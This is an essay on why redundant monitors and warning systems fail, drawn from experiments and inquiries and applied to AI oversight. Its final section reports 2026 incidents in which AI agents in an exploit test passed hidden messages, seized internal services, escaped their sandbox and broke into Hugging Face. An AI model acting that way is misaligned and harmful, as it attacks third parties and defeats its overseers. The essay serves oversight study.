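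*Application*, a textbook chapter that reanalyses their data, gives the payoffs. Everyone received 1 if someone volunteered and 0.2 if nobody did, and volunteering cost 0.2, a quarter of the 0.8 gained from having a volunteer. The table compares the equilibrium rates of volunteering with the rates the chapter estimates by fitting a model of imperfect choice to the players' decisions. The chances that nobody volunteers follow from those rates.

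| Group size | Each volunteers, equilibrium | Each volunteers, fitted to the data | Nobody volunteers, equilibrium | Nobody volunteers, fitted to the data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 75% | 67% | 6% | 11% |
| 3 | 50% | 50% | 13% | 13% |
| 6 | 24% | 31% | 19% | 11% |
| 9 | 16% | 24% | 21% | 9% |
| 12 | 12% | 20% | 22% | 7% |

The departure from the theory comes from a small amount of noise. In the fitted model, players usually but don't always choose the better option, which pulls everyone's rate of volunteering towards 50%. In a pair, this makes volunteering rarer than the theory predicts. In a group of 12, it raises each player's rate from 12% to 20%, which cuts the chance that nobody volunteers by two-thirds. Players also differed from one another more than the simple model allows. Goeree and colleagues tried adding a private satisfaction from volunteering, which varied between people,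 and a dislike of volunteering when someone else had also done so.

Both ideas make sense for AI monitors. If one person in a group likes raising alarms, the group needs little else to get a warning out. A monitor might stay quiet to avoid duplicating a report, even when a second report would have confirmed the first.

In Kopányi-Peuker's experiment, a higher cost made people less willing to volunteer in the smallest groups but not in larger ones, and willingness did not consistently fall as groups grew.

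Hillenbrand, Werner and Winter (2025), in *Willingness to volunteer among remote workers is insensitive to the team size*, tested the game in a real workplace. They hired over 2,000 people through a German online job website to rate forum comments for hate speech, without telling them it was an experiment. After the first batch, each worker could volunteer to rate 30 more comments. If at least one team member volunteered, every member received a 90-cent bonus. Teams had 3, 30 or 300 members, and nobody knew whether a colleague had already done the work.

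Between 51% and 55% of workers volunteered, with no significant differences between team sizes. About 93% recalled the size of their team correctly, so the result was not due to workers overlooking it. Nor was it due to enjoyment of the task, since among workers whose pay depended only on themselves, 68% carried on for the bonus but only 27% did so without one. In a team of 300, about 150 people volunteered when only one was needed. A team of three would still have had no volunteer about one time in nine.

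Part of the reason may be that workers underestimated their colleagues. In teams of 300 it was practically certain that someone else would volunteer, but the average worker put the chance at 71%. That cannot be the whole explanation, because the workers most confident in their colleagues were also the most likely to volunteer, while the theory predicts that they would not volunteer. Hillenbrand and colleagues suggest that people who expect others to do their share don't want to look selfish, even to themselves.

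The purpose of the work also seems to have mattered. When workers in a further experiment learned that their volunteering served no purpose beyond the bonus, team size did make a significant difference. People who monitor AI for danger presumably think their work has a point, so on this evidence they may free-ride less than the models suggest. But a volunteer on the website gave up about a quarter of an hour, while an evaluator that reports a client could lose most of its income. We can't tell from the experiment whether a sense of purpose would still motivate people who faced a loss that large.

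### A second pair of eyes

Even a monitor willing to raise an alarm must first notice a problem, and people who have help tend to notice less. Skitka's *Automation*, a report for NASA, describes an experiment in which 80 students flew simulated flights and had to respond to 100 events, such as a gauge entering its red zone. Half the students had an automated aid that announced events and recommended what to do. The aid failed to announce six events and gave wrong advice on six others. The students knew that the aid could fail and that the gauges were always right.

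Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, more than 13 times the 0.18 missed by students without it. If those with the aid had watched as carefully as those without, person and machine together would have missed about 0.2 events in 100 when the aid gave no alert, instead of over 2.4. Students with the aid also followed its wrong advice in an average of 3.92 of six cases, even though the gauges in front of them contradicted it.

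The students estimated that the aid caught about 81% of events, when it caught 94%, so overestimating the aid does not explain why they did this. People can evidently believe that a tool misses one event in five and still stop checking for the events it misses. A developer that uses software to scan its agents' logs could face the same problem, and telling staff the software's error rate may not be enough to solve it. The aid still helped overall in this experiment, because students with it responded correctly to about 89 events in 100, compared with 84 for students without it.

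In 2000 Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found that two-person crews were just as likely as people working alone to overlook events that the automation had failed to announce, and just as likely to follow its wrong instructions. If two people each independently missed 41% of unannounced events, the rate in the earlier study, they would both miss only about 17%. Training about the bias reduced the number of times people followed bad advice, but not the number of events they overlooked.

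Professional pilots flying in crews show the same problem as students, even after explicit training to verify the automation's output. Mosier, Skitka and Heers tried making pilots accountable for their performance, but this had no significant effect. Pilots who said they felt accountable did double-check the automation more and make fewer errors. That finding came from a post hoc analysis, though, and careful pilots may simply be more likely to feel accountable. Still, assigning each AI monitoring task to a named person may not make that person check more carefully if they don't feel responsible.

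Hospitals have relied on double checks for decades, especially in children's wards, where a misplaced decimal point can be fatal. In *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors*, Westbrook and colleagues (2021) had observers follow 298 nurses in a children's hospital as they gave 5,140 doses. Hospital policy required a second nurse to check 3,563 of those doses. Among these, double-checked doses were not significantly less likely to involve an error than the rest.

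The way the nurses checked may explain this. Only 36 of the 3,563 doses, or 1%, received an independent check, in which the second nurse worked out the answer without help. In 92.5% of cases the first nurse shared information that could influence the second, for instance by reading out a calculated dose and asking for agreement. Westbrook and colleagues call this a *primed* check. The study included too few independent checks to show much about whether independent checking works. It does show that professionals can follow a rule requiring two people to check and still do almost no independent checking.

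Where the policy left the choice to nurses, they asked for a check on about a quarter of doses, and the odds of an error were 29% lower for those doses. Nurses may check more thoroughly when they have a reason to. They may also have chosen to check when errors were already less likely, so the comparison doesn't prove that checking caused the difference.

A systematic review by Koyama and colleagues (2020), *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors*, found 13 studies, only three of them of good quality. One of the three found fewer errors with double checks, another found no association, and the third reported only how often staff complied. None of the 13 measured whether double checks reduced harm to patients. The review found insufficient evidence that double checks are better than single ones. This lack of evidence is striking given how much of nurses'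 time double checks take, but it does not show that they fail.

An outside evaluator risks being primed by the developer's view when the developer chooses the logs, explains what they mean and shares its own conclusion before the evaluator has reached one. Recording findings before seeing anyone else's would reduce this risk, and it also guards against cascades.

### Programs written apart

Even checkers who never meet can make the same mistakes. In the 1980s some engineers hoped to make software very reliable by having separate teams write the same program and choosing the output by majority vote. Their reliability calculations held only if the programs failed independently. Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming*, tested that assumption. Students at two American universities, working separately from the same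 specification, wrote 27 versions of a program that used simulated radar data to decide whether to launch an interceptor against a missile.

Knight and Leveson ran every version on a million test cases. The programs were reliable, failing about 700 times on average, and six never failed. If they had failed independently at those rates, two or more would have failed on the same case about 130 times. This happened 1,255 times, and in two cases eight programs failed together. The programmers had worked separately and had not copied from each other, but they tended to make mistakes in the same places because some parts of the problem were harder than others.

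Adding a second version removed about 98% of the failures in this experiment, although critics of redundancy sometimes cite the result as if it showed that a second version was useless. A typical single program failed on about 700 cases in a million, while two programs failed together on about 13, averaged over all possible pairs. If the failures had been independent, pairs would have failed together on fewer than one case in a million. The beta factor, here the share of a program's failures that a typical partner also had, was only about 2%, yet pairs failed together some 36 times as often as engineers assuming independence would have calculated.

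A small overlap had such a large effect because the programs were so reliable. AI monitors are far less reliable. If each of two monitors misses 30% of dangers, a 2% overlap raises the chance that both miss one only from 9% to 9.2%. Overlap would matter for such monitors only if it were much larger, and it could well be. The programmers had a fixed specification and known right answers, whereas evaluators have to decide for themselves what to test, and all of them will miss a danger that nobody has thought of.

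### From individuals to organisations

The pilots, nurses and online workers in these experiments are the participants who most resemble the monitors of AI. They decided alone or in small crews, and nobody in the experiments had to persuade a legal department. How far the results apply to monitoring AI depends on what causes each effect.

Knight and Leveson's result should carry over best to AI monitoring, because it depends on the difficulty of the problem rather than on anyone's state of mind. Even if two evaluators have good legal support and good reputations, they will tend to miss the same hard cases if they think about AI models in the same way.

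The bystander effect is less certain to apply to organisations. Hortensius and de Gelder (2018) argue that it comes largely from a reflex, in which other people's presence increases a bystander's distress and the bystander then freezes or avoids the situation, depending on personality. If they are right, an organisation that discusses a test result over several weeks should be fairly safe from the effect. But an organisation learns of a danger through a particular person, often one looking at a strange log entry while colleagues nearby seem unconcerned. That person is much like a student in the smoky room experiment, and what the organisation later decides depends on whether he or she mentions the entry.

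Organisations can also give somebody the job of responding, which Darley and Latané deliberately ruled out by keeping the experimenter out of the discussion. Their students could not talk to one another either, whereas an evaluator can usually ask a rival whether it has reported something, unless a contract forbids it.

On the other hand, a company that reports its own failure risks a lawsuit, whereas the students risked looking foolish and spoiling an experiment. The company can also pay lawyers to find reasons to wait. The experiments included neither condition, so the high rates of volunteering among online workers don't show that companies would report their failures promptly.

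Concern for reputation could make evaluators either more or less likely to publish warnings. Hillenbrand and colleagues' workers volunteered more when they expected others to, so a field in which most monitors publish their warnings might make the silent ones uncomfortable. But evaluators also have a reputation for discretion to protect, since developers choose whom to hire. No experiment with students or online workers could measure which reputation matters more to an evaluator.

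## Case histories from intelligence, finance, health and nuclear safety

Official inquiries into past failures cover conditions that the experiments left out, such as secrecy rules, risks to people's careers and more work than staff could finish. Investigators could read files and question witnesses, so they could often establish who had a signal on a given date and what that person did with it.

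### Two agencies and no owner

In January 2000 the CIA tracked several suspected al-Qaeda members to a meeting in Kuala Lumpur. Two of them, Khalid al-Mihdhar and Nawaf al-Hazmi, flew to Los Angeles that month and were later among the hijackers of 11 September 2001. The 9/11 Commission, an independent body Congress created to investigate the attacks, traced what the CIA and FBI had known about the two men.

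| When | Who held the signal | What it was | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2000 | CIA | Mihdhar had a US visa | The CIA did not tell the FBI or put him on a watchlist |
| March 2000 | CIA | Hazmi had flown to Los Angeles | Several officers opened the cable, but none acted |
| January 2001 | CIA | A source recognised a planner of the USS Cole bombing in a photograph from Kuala Lumpur | The CIA did not tell the FBI agents investigating the bombing |
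| June 2001 | A CIA analyst | All of the above | He met those FBI agents and did not mention it |
| August 2001 | An FBI analyst working at the CIA | The visa and the flight | She saw at once what they meant, and a search began |

The cable about Hazmi's flight sat in CIA files for more than 17 months before anyone acted on it. When the 9/11 Commission asked whose job it was to manage the case, the CIA's head of operations said everyone involved was responsible. The head of the al-Qaeda unit did not think it was his job to direct others. The officer who had followed the Kuala Lumpur meeting had moved to other work by the time the cable arrived. The National Security Agency, which had intercepted the first clues, could have worked out Hazmi's full name from its own database, but it waited for someone to ask. The commission compared the agencies to hospital specialists who each order tests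 for a patient with no attending physician.

In December 1998 the director of central intelligence wrote in a memo that the country was at war with al-Qaeda and that he wanted no resources spared, but the order did not help. The head of the NSA thought the memo applied only to the CIA. CIA officials thought they were already doing all they could, so they assumed it was meant for other agencies.

At the June 2001 meeting, the FBI agents asked why someone had photographed the men in Kuala Lumpur. The CIA analyst stayed silent because he believed, as he later said, that he had no authority to answer the FBI's questions about CIA information. An FBI analyst who had brought the photographs took his silence as evidence that he knew nothing, as monitors do in an informational cascade. Two days later Mihdhar received a new US visa.

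A colleague saw the significance of the old files in August only because a CIA official had asked her to reread them in her free time. Her find led to a search request a week later, but an FBI analyst marked it "routine", which allowed 30 days for a response. The search went to a single agent who had never handled a counterterrorism lead. An experienced agent asked to join but was turned away because the analyst misunderstood the rules on sharing intelligence with criminal investigators. The assigned agent sent a request to Los Angeles on 11 September.

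The commission lists ten missed opportunities of this kind. In five, one agency failed to tell another what it knew. In four, an agency failed to see the importance of information it already had or to connect it with other information. The last was a failure to plan how to follow the suspects. Better sharing would therefore have addressed about half the list. The Department of Justice Office of the Inspector General separately studied five opportunities for the FBI to learn about the two men.

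Senior officials may also fail to act on a warning that they consider another agency's responsibility. In August 2001 the FBI arrested Zacarias Moussaoui, a flight student whom a local agent suspected of planning a hijacking. On 23 August the director of central intelligence received a briefing about him titled "Islamic Extremist Learns to Fly". The director considered it an FBI case and did not raise it with the FBI or the White House. The acting head of the FBI did not hear about the arrest until the day of the 11 September attacks.

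The 9/11 Commission was cautious about whether a faster warning would have prevented the attacks. Neither Mihdhar nor Hazmi was a pilot, and al-Qaeda had coped before when some of its operatives could not enter the country. The commissioners thought a bigger search might have found the two men in time, but only with luck.

### A central body that did not think it was the owner

Congress responded in 2004 by creating the National Counterterrorism Center (NCTC) as the government's main body for combining intelligence about terrorism. On 25 December 2009 a Nigerian man, Umar Farouk Abdulmutallab, tried to blow up an airliner approaching Detroit. His device caught fire but did not explode.

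Abdulmutallab's father had gone to the US embassy in Abuja on 18 November, 37 days earlier, worried that extremists in Yemen were influencing his son. Since mid-October, intelligence agencies had also collected fragments about the plans of al-Qaeda's branch in Yemen and about an unidentified man who was probably Abdulmutallab. The White House (2010) review found that analysts at both the CIA and the NCTC could see all of this. The government had deliberately given both agencies the job of combining such facts, which the review calls "intentional redundancy", but neither agency combined them.

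The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Report on the Attempted Terrorist Attack on Northwest Airlines Flight 253* (2010) lists 14 points of failure. Analysts at the CIA, the NCTC and the NSA were all concentrating on threats to Americans inside Yemen. This was a common-cause failure, because the agencies had separate staff but the same priority drew their attention away from the same danger.

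Each office also relied on another to do the checking. The State Department had its own duty to decide who could enter the country, but it relied on the intelligence agencies' watchlists. The NCTC's watchlist office processed the reports it received and did not look for more. Embassy officials had recommended putting Abdulmutallab on the No Fly List, but staff at headquarters judged the evidence too thin. They did not search the databases that held evidence that would have strengthened the case.

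The committee found that no agency considered itself responsible for tracking all terrorist threats. By law, the NCTC was the primary organisation for this work, yet it told the committee that no one body had "sole responsibility" for piecing together the intelligence or for failing to do so. Its daily reports followed only the most serious threats, and no office there examined the rest. The committee also judged that the NCTC had too few staff for the work. Giving an agency a job by law evidently does not guarantee that its staff will see the job as theirs, or that there will be enough of them to do it.

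The two inquiries reached different conclusions about whether poor information sharing contributed to the failure. The White House concluded that it did not appear to have done so. The Senate committee found that the CIA had not circulated a key report until after the attack, and that a misconfigured computer profile had kept an FBI analyst from seeing relevant files. These findings are compatible because the two agencies responsible for combining the facts had them, while other people who might have noticed the connection by chance did not. The planned redundancy therefore failed for reasons other than sharing, but fewer people could have caught the mistake than the number of agencies suggests.

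They also differ about the remedy. The White House saw no need to reorganise and called for a process to track each serious threat and hold departments accountable for following it up. The NCTC wanted a team effort without a clearly identified "lane of responsibility". Two senators on the committee, Saxby Chambliss and Richard Burr, replied that overlapping analysis is a valuable check but no substitute for having one agency that is ultimately responsible. The case fits Sagan's account of guards who rely on one another, although neither inquiry tested whether analysts would have searched harder if they had been alone. The inquiries show that both agencies lacked time and good search tools, which would have hampered a lone agency too.

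### Warnings inside the IMF

The International Monetary Fund (IMF) monitors the world economy and is supposed to warn its member governments of trouble. Nobody doubted that this was its job, yet it gave few clear warnings before the financial crisis that began in 2007, according to the IMF Independent Evaluation Office's *IMF Performance in the Run-Up to the Financial and Economic Crisis* (2011). The evaluators asked whether the IMF had identified the weaknesses that led to the crisis and told its members about them. They did not fault it for failing to predict the date or size of the crisis.

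Parts of the IMF had identified many of these risks. One of its two main publications, the *Global Financial Stability Report*, described several of them, but in general terms and alongside reassuring conclusions. The other, the *World Economic Outlook*, was more optimistic, and IMF leaders based most of their public statements on it. Its April 2007 edition forecast strong growth and said that global risks had declined. In a survey, almost half of the economists who worked on individual countries said they seldom or never used the *Global Financial Stability Report*.

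The IMF's chief economist, Raghuram Rajan, gave the clearest warning. In August 2005 he told a conference of central bankers that a loss of confidence could freeze lending between banks and cause a full-blown liquidity crisis, in which sound borrowers can't get cash. Lending between banks ran into trouble about two years later. The IMF posted his speech on its website but did not change its work programme or later reports in response. The general tone of its publications first became cautious in October 2007, about 26 months after the speech.

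Staff most often explained this to the evaluators by saying they had thought Rajan's scenario improbable. Some said that colleagues resented his taking the lead on financial matters. The evaluators concluded that it was unclear who was responsible for following up. Rajan's public speech would count as notification under almost any definition, since it reached both his employer and the central banks, but nobody had to act on it.

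The IMF's staff also had reasons to keep quiet. Several senior staff told the IMF Independent Evaluation Office that strongly contrary views could "ruin one's career", and staff saw no penalty for agreeing with a conventional assessment that later proved wrong. In terms of the volunteer's dilemma, they stood to lose much more by speaking up than by staying silent. Many believed they could not be too critical of the largest shareholders because, as one put it, "you're owned by these governments". Teams seemed more comfortable delivering hard messages to smaller economies. AI evaluators that depend on the largest developers may be similarly tempted to save their bluntest findings for smaller ones.

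The evaluators found that IMF staff ignored or misread much of the data they had, and that in 2008 the IMF estimated very large losses without any extra access. Lack of data was therefore not a core reason for the failure. In their formal reply, staff said that they had cited many of the vulnerabilities in Britain and the United States but had misjudged their importance to the whole system (IMF 2011). That would make the failure mainly one of recognition, but this can't be the whole explanation, because some board members and internal reviewers had objected to the optimistic tone as early as 2005, and the review process did not ensure that anyone answered them. The IMF has acknowledged that it did not warn in a "sufficiently early, pointed, and effective way".

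### A duty to act or explain

After the crisis the EU created the European Systemic Risk Board, which watches for dangers to the financial system as a whole. The board can't order anyone to act, but when it sees a serious risk, it may send a recommendation to a government, a regulator or another EU body. The recipients then have an *act-or-explain duty*, which means they must tell the board and the main EU institutions what they have done, or justify doing nothing. The AI Office has no such duty when it closes an alert from its scientific panel.

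Recipients mostly comply with the board's recommendations. One of the earliest concerned the *countercyclical buffer*, extra capital that banks build up in good times to absorb losses in bad ones. In the board's second assessment of that recommendation, every recipient was fully or largely compliant, according to JD Supra's *European Systemic Risk Board Assessment*. But this grade measures only whether authorities followed the guidance on setting the buffer, not whether the warning arrived in time. It also doesn't show whether the recommendation changed what authorities did, because those that already agreed with it would get the same grade as those it persuaded.

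Checking compliance is very slow. For the 2014 buffer recommendation, first reports were due by the end of June 2016, and the board approved its assessment of them in February 2019 (European Systemic Risk Board, 2019). In December 2021 the board recommended that authorities prepare to coordinate during a large cyberattack, and its *Summary Compliance Report* on one part of that recommendation came out four and a half years later (European Systemic Risk Board, 2026). For a 2019 recommendation, the deadline for replies moved from December 2023 to June 2025, according to a separate *Summary Compliance Report* (2026).

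These intervals suit a danger that builds over several years, like a credit boom, but not an AI agent loose in someone's network. An act-or-explain duty doesn't require such long intervals, however, and a law could give it a two-day deadline.

Secrecy could also weaken the duty, because officials risk little by writing an excuse that nobody outside government sees. The European Systemic Risk Board decides case by case whether to publish a recommendation, and it notes in *Recommendations* that publicity can encourage compliance.

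### When the owner is late

International health law assigns duties more clearly than any of these arrangements. Under the International Health Regulations of 2005, which bind almost every country, a government must notify the World Health Organization (WHO) of a possible international emergency within 24 hours of assessing it. WHO's director-general then takes advice from an expert committee and decides whether to declare an emergency. The 24 hours start only once the government has assessed the event, so the rule does not help with an outbreak that doctors have not recognised.

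In the West African Ebola epidemic, delays came both before and after that notification. The first known victim, a small boy in Guinea, died in late December 2013. Local health workers noticed a cluster of deaths in January but took the disease for something like cholera, and a French laboratory identified Ebola only in March. WHO announced the outbreak on 23 March 2014. Its director-general, Margaret Chan, declared an emergency 138 days later, on 8 August. By then, countries had reported more than 1,700 cases and 900 deaths.

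It took about 12 weeks for anyone to recognise the disease, and almost 20 more for the one person who could declare an emergency to do so. During the second period, WHO did send experts to the region. But a panel commissioned by WHO and led by Barbara Stocking, a former head of Oxfam GB, concluded in 2015 that the delay in declaring an emergency was unjustifiable.

Médecins Sans Frontières, an outside organisation whose doctors were treating patients, had raised the alarm more loudly. On 31 March it described the spread of the epidemic as unprecedented, and a WHO spokesman publicly disagreed the next day. In June the charity said the epidemic was out of control. WHO was not obliged to give a reasoned answer to either statement.

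Only the director-general could declare the emergency, so diffusion of responsibility and free-riding can't explain this delay. According to internal emails that the Associated Press obtained in 2015, WHO officials worried about angering the affected countries and damaging their economies. Critics had also accused WHO of overreacting to the 2009 flu pandemic, which may have made its leaders more hesitant. Giving one person the decision makes clear who should speak, but it also concentrates the political burden on that person. The choice was also all or nothing, because the regulations had no intermediate level of alert. Stocking's panel suggested creating one.

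### Warnings from instruments built for something else

On the morning of 28 April 1986, a worker at Sweden's Forsmark nuclear plant set off a radiation alarm, although he had not come from a contaminated part of the plant. Managers suspected a leak at the plant and evacuated most of the staff, but the reactors were sound and other Swedish stations were also recording high radiation. By the afternoon, the mixture of radioactive substances and the direction of the wind pointed to a reactor accident in the Soviet Union.

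A reactor at Chernobyl, about 1,100 kilometres away, had exploded early on Saturday. Soviet officials had known for more than two days and had already evacuated the nearest town. When Swedish diplomats asked, they denied knowing of an accident. They then announced it on television that evening, about 12 hours after the alarm at Forsmark and nearly three days after the explosion. No treaty had required them to tell other countries. Five months later governments adopted one that did, the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident.

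Forsmark's instruments were there to protect the plant's workers, but they could also detect fallout from a Soviet reactor without anyone's permission because it crossed the border. The Swedes could speak freely about it because they needed nothing from the Soviet operator. Outsiders can similarly find traces of an AI agent breaking into another company's computers, but a dangerous result in a developer's internal test leaves no such traces.

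Overlapping monitors had a more mixed record with the ozone layer. In May 1985 Joe Farman, Brian Gardiner and Jonathan Shanklin of the British Antarctic Survey reported in *Nature* that ozone above their station at Halley Bay had fallen steeply each spring. October averages were around 300 Dobson units (the standard measure of ozone overhead) when readings began in the 1950s, and below 200 by 1984. The instrument was old and simple, but the Survey had used the same method in the same place for almost three decades.

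NASA had a far more sophisticated monitor, the Nimbus 7 satellite, which had measured ozone over the whole planet since late 1978. Its software flagged values below 180 units as suspect because nobody had seen ozone that low before, but it kept the readings, contrary to a popular story that NASA's computers threw them away. NASA scientists noticed a cluster of these flags over the Antarctic in 1984 and compared them with readings from a ground station at the South Pole. The station had reported normal ozone, which turned out to be a measurement error, so the second monitor gave the scientists a reason to doubt a correct signal.

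The satellite team was preparing to present its findings when the British paper appeared. The satellite data then confirmed the ozone loss and showed that it extended over the whole continent, which a few ground stations could not have shown. So a faulty second monitor delayed the discovery, which became convincing once good monitors confirmed it. A Japanese scientist, Shigeru Chubachi, had also reported unusually low ozone from another Antarctic station in 1984, but his record was shorter and attracted little attention.

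### What false alarms cost

WHO's experience after 2009 raises the question of whether people stop listening to a monitor that is often wrong. US tornado warnings provide unusually good data on this, because forecasters issue thousands of them and it is clear whether a tornado followed. About three-quarters are false alarms.

*False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (Simmons and Sutter, 2009) compared deaths and injuries from tornadoes between 1986 and 2004 with the local *false-alarm ratio*, the share of warnings that no tornado followed. After controlling for factors such as storm strength and population density, an increase of one standard deviation in the ratio was associated with 12% to 29% more deaths and 14% to 32% more injuries. The effect was about as large as that of warning time, so forecasters could not expect to save lives by issuing more warnings if this also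 raised the false-alarm ratio.

Later surveys are less consistent. Joseph Trainor and colleagues (2015), in *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect*, interviewed about 800 people and found that those in counties with higher false-alarm ratios were less likely to take protective action. But people's beliefs about how often warnings were false were unrelated to the actual ratio where they lived, so it is hard to see how the ratio could have influenced them. JungKyu Rhys Lim, Brooke Fisher Liu and Michael Egnoto (2019), in *Cry Wolf Effect?*, surveyed over 4,000 people in the south-eastern states. The actual ratio did not predict whether people took shelter, and those who thought false alarms were more common were, if anything, more likely to do so.

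None of these studies was an experiment. Counties with many false alarms may differ from others in ways that Simmons and Sutter could not measure, such as how well people's houses withstand wind. Unlike casualty counts, survey answers show only what people say they do. A moderate false-alarm effect seems plausible, but the evidence doesn't support treating it as a law of human behaviour.

If two of the three invented AI monitors had to agree before raising an alarm, about 78% of alarms would be false, close to the figure for tornado warnings. If any one monitor could raise an alarm alone, over 96% would be false. People in tornado country still take warnings seriously at least some of the time, but there is no comparable evidence for warnings that are false over 96% of the time. A tornado warning is also proved right or wrong within an hour or so, while people might dispute for months whether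 an alarm about an AI model was false or early.

The people who receive AI alarms would mostly be officials and engineers rather than the general public. They are likely to struggle with workload as much as disbelief. The former head of the CIA's Counterterrorist Center remembered the Kuala Lumpur case as interesting but one among many. In August 2001 an official at FBI headquarters complained that the Minneapolis office had worded its request about Moussaoui to get people "spun up", and the Minneapolis supervisor replied that this was exactly what he intended.

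### Hindsight and the choice of cases

That supervisor added that he was trying to stop someone from crashing a plane into the World Trade Center. The remark now sounds like a precise warning. At the time, headquarters was dealing with many other threats, most of which seemed to be overseas, and had no proof that Moussaoui was a terrorist.

The historian Roberta Wohlstetter described this problem in *Pearl Harbor* (1962), her study of the Japanese attack of 1941. American officials had plenty of clues, which she called signals, but far more information that was irrelevant or pointed elsewhere, which she called noise. Anyone can tell signals from noise after an attack. Beforehand, she wrote, the evidence is "almost sure to be ambiguous", so a country must accept uncertainty (quoted by History News Network). Thomas Schelling added in a foreword to her book that surprise includes dangers that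 "everyone assumes somebody else is taking care of" (reproduced in SKMurphy's *Thomas Schelling on Strategic Surprise*, 2018).

The Senate committee acknowledged that it had the benefit of hindsight. Officials had told it repeatedly that the reports on Abdulmutallab were among thousands of others. Five thousand reports contain about 12.5 million possible pairs, and investigators know from the start which pair matters. The difficulty of finding that pair beforehand weakens the claim that an analyst should have seen the whole plot, although limiting a name search and leaving a report unsent were mistakes even without hindsight.

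Inquiries also begin with a failure, so they rarely examine the times the same arrangement worked. Analysts at both agencies had overlapping duties in December 2009, but presumably they also did when the government stopped other plots. If unclear responsibility is just as common among successes, finding it in a failure is weak evidence that it caused the failure. The White House review used the successes to argue that no reorganisation was necessary, but it gave no figures for them and most were secret, so readers cannot check that inference either.

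The cases of outside monitors have the opposite bias, toward successes. Forsmark and Halley Bay are famous because their findings were correct, while few people remember a station that blamed a foreign accident for what turned out to be its own leak. Some of the dates are more reliable than the explanations. Nobody disputes that 138 days passed between WHO's announcement and its declaration, but any estimate of how many lives an earlier declaration would have saved depends on assumptions about how governments would have responded.

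Records that cover every event, including those that ended well, avoid much of this bias. The Thai study of outbreaks used such records, so it could report how often each step was late, a rate that cannot be calculated from a collection of disasters.

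## AI incidents of 2026: who noticed, who was told, and when

Several times in 2026, AI agents attacked or disrupted computer systems that had nothing to do with them, mostly during training or tests. Developers, evaluators and victims have published enough dates to work out where some of the warnings stalled. The most complete record is of the July break-in at Hugging Face.

### Warnings inside OpenAI before the break-in

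The agents that broke into Hugging Face were working on ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can turn a software flaw into a working attack. OpenAI ran it with some safeguards off, in an environment designed to keep the agents off the internet and apart from one another. The table traces the signals using OpenAI's technical report of August 2026 and Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026).

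| When | Who held the signal | What they knew | What happened next | Where it stalled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late May | A team at OpenAI | Agents were leaving one another messages and reaching the internet without permission | In early July, the leaders in charge of incidents still did not know about the messages | Recognising or telling |
| 27 June | OpenAI's on-call staff | ExploitGym agents were exchanging messages and moving around the internal network | Staff let the test continue | Recognising |
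| 5 July | OpenAI's incident responders | Agents had taken control of a shared service | Responders replaced the service, and tests resumed on 7 July | Recognising |
| 8–13 July | Nobody at OpenAI | Nothing | Agents reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face | Noticing |
| By 13 July | Hugging Face | An AI agent system was inside its network | It removed the intruder and told the public on 16 July | It did not know whose agents they were |
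| 17 July | OpenAI | AI agents had attacked Hugging Face | It asked whether its own data was affected | Recognising |
| 20 July | OpenAI | Its own agents were probably responsible | It told Hugging Face the same day | Nowhere |

On 12 May, during training, an agent left a note in a shared store of software packages asking for a missing file. Other agents found such notes and added their own. An internal OpenAI team saw some of this around 26 May, two weeks after the first note. OpenAI does not say which team it was, whether its members thought the behaviour was dangerous, or whom they told.

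On 27 June a security tool flagged a scan of OpenAI's internal network. On-call staff traced the scan to ExploitGym agents and discovered that the agents were using the package store as a message board. They advised that the test did not need to stop. Diffusion of responsibility can't easily explain this advice, because judging the alert was their job and they did it. OpenAI doesn't give their reasons, but a network scan may have looked like a normal part of a hacking test. The staff also didn't know that agents had taken administrator-level control of the package store the evening before, which nobody discovered until 5 July.

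By then the agents' heavy use had made the store unavailable. Responders took it offline and blocked the routes the agents had used, and on 6 July OpenAI reported the flaw to JFrog, which makes the software. But OpenAI says the leaders responsible for detection and response did not know about the message board or understand why it mattered. The on-call staff had known about it for eight days, and the internal team for nearly six weeks. Swaminathan and Danks worried about this kind of gap between teams in one company.

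OpenAI appears to have treated the takeover as a software flaw, which it repaired. Agents found another way onto the internet in the first minutes of 8 July, and by that afternoon they had a new message board. OpenAI reports no alert between the restart on 7 July and 19 July.

OpenAI says that, in hindsight, some of these signals "could have triggered an earlier response". TNW's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* goes further in its headline, from an earlier response to prevention. An earlier pause probably would have prevented the break-in if it had lasted until someone understood the message board. A pause of a day or two in June would have made no difference, because the agents responsible started work on or after 7 July.

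### Two companies with half the evidence each

Hugging Face discovered the intrusion because its security system, which uses AI to sort alerts, connected several suspicious signals. The company may still have lost time over the weekend. The break-in began on a Saturday, and the company has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a responder within minutes, "any day of the week". Its staff also lost time when they tried to analyse the attack with commercial AI models, whose safety filters blocked the material, so they switched to an open model on their own computers.

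Published dates for the intrusion differ because they cover different activity. OpenAI dates the compromise of Hugging Face's systems to 11–13 July. Hugging Face's later timeline runs from 9 July to the afternoon of 13 July, after its security team cut off network access, according to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*. But the agents were inside the company's infrastructure for only about two and a half days, according to a Hugging Face passage that skybrian quotes in *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*. This shorter period fits OpenAI's dates. The earlier actions in the timeline apparently come from logs of an outside computer that the agents used to prepare the attack.

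Hugging Face reported the attack to law enforcement, but it could not warn the developer because it didn't know which model was behind the agents. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but only as a customer concerned about its own data. By then OpenAI had three signs that its agents were getting out of their test environments, and Hugging Face had publicly described an attack by a swarm of AI agents, but nobody connected the two.

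The two companies made the connection three days later, partly by luck. On 19 July an alert at OpenAI led responders to agents that were targeting the company's own systems in a separate attack from the Hugging Face break-in. Among the files these agents had stored, the responders found Hugging Face passwords and access keys. Hugging Face confirmed on 20 July that it had already replaced two of these, and that it had found the name of an OpenAI server in its own investigation. If Hugging Face had found that name by 17 July, the two companies could have solved the case in their first conversation.

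OpenAI told Hugging Face about the incident roughly eight weeks after an OpenAI team first saw it. Almost all of that delay came before OpenAI recognised what had happened. Once it did, it told Hugging Face the same day and the public the next day.

Responders began stopping the tests about five and a half hours after the 19 July alert. In that time, agents read 956 stored secrets, including login details for the security tool that had raised the alert. OpenAI does not report that the agents tampered with the tool, but a monitor whose login details are stored in the system it watches can fail along with that system.

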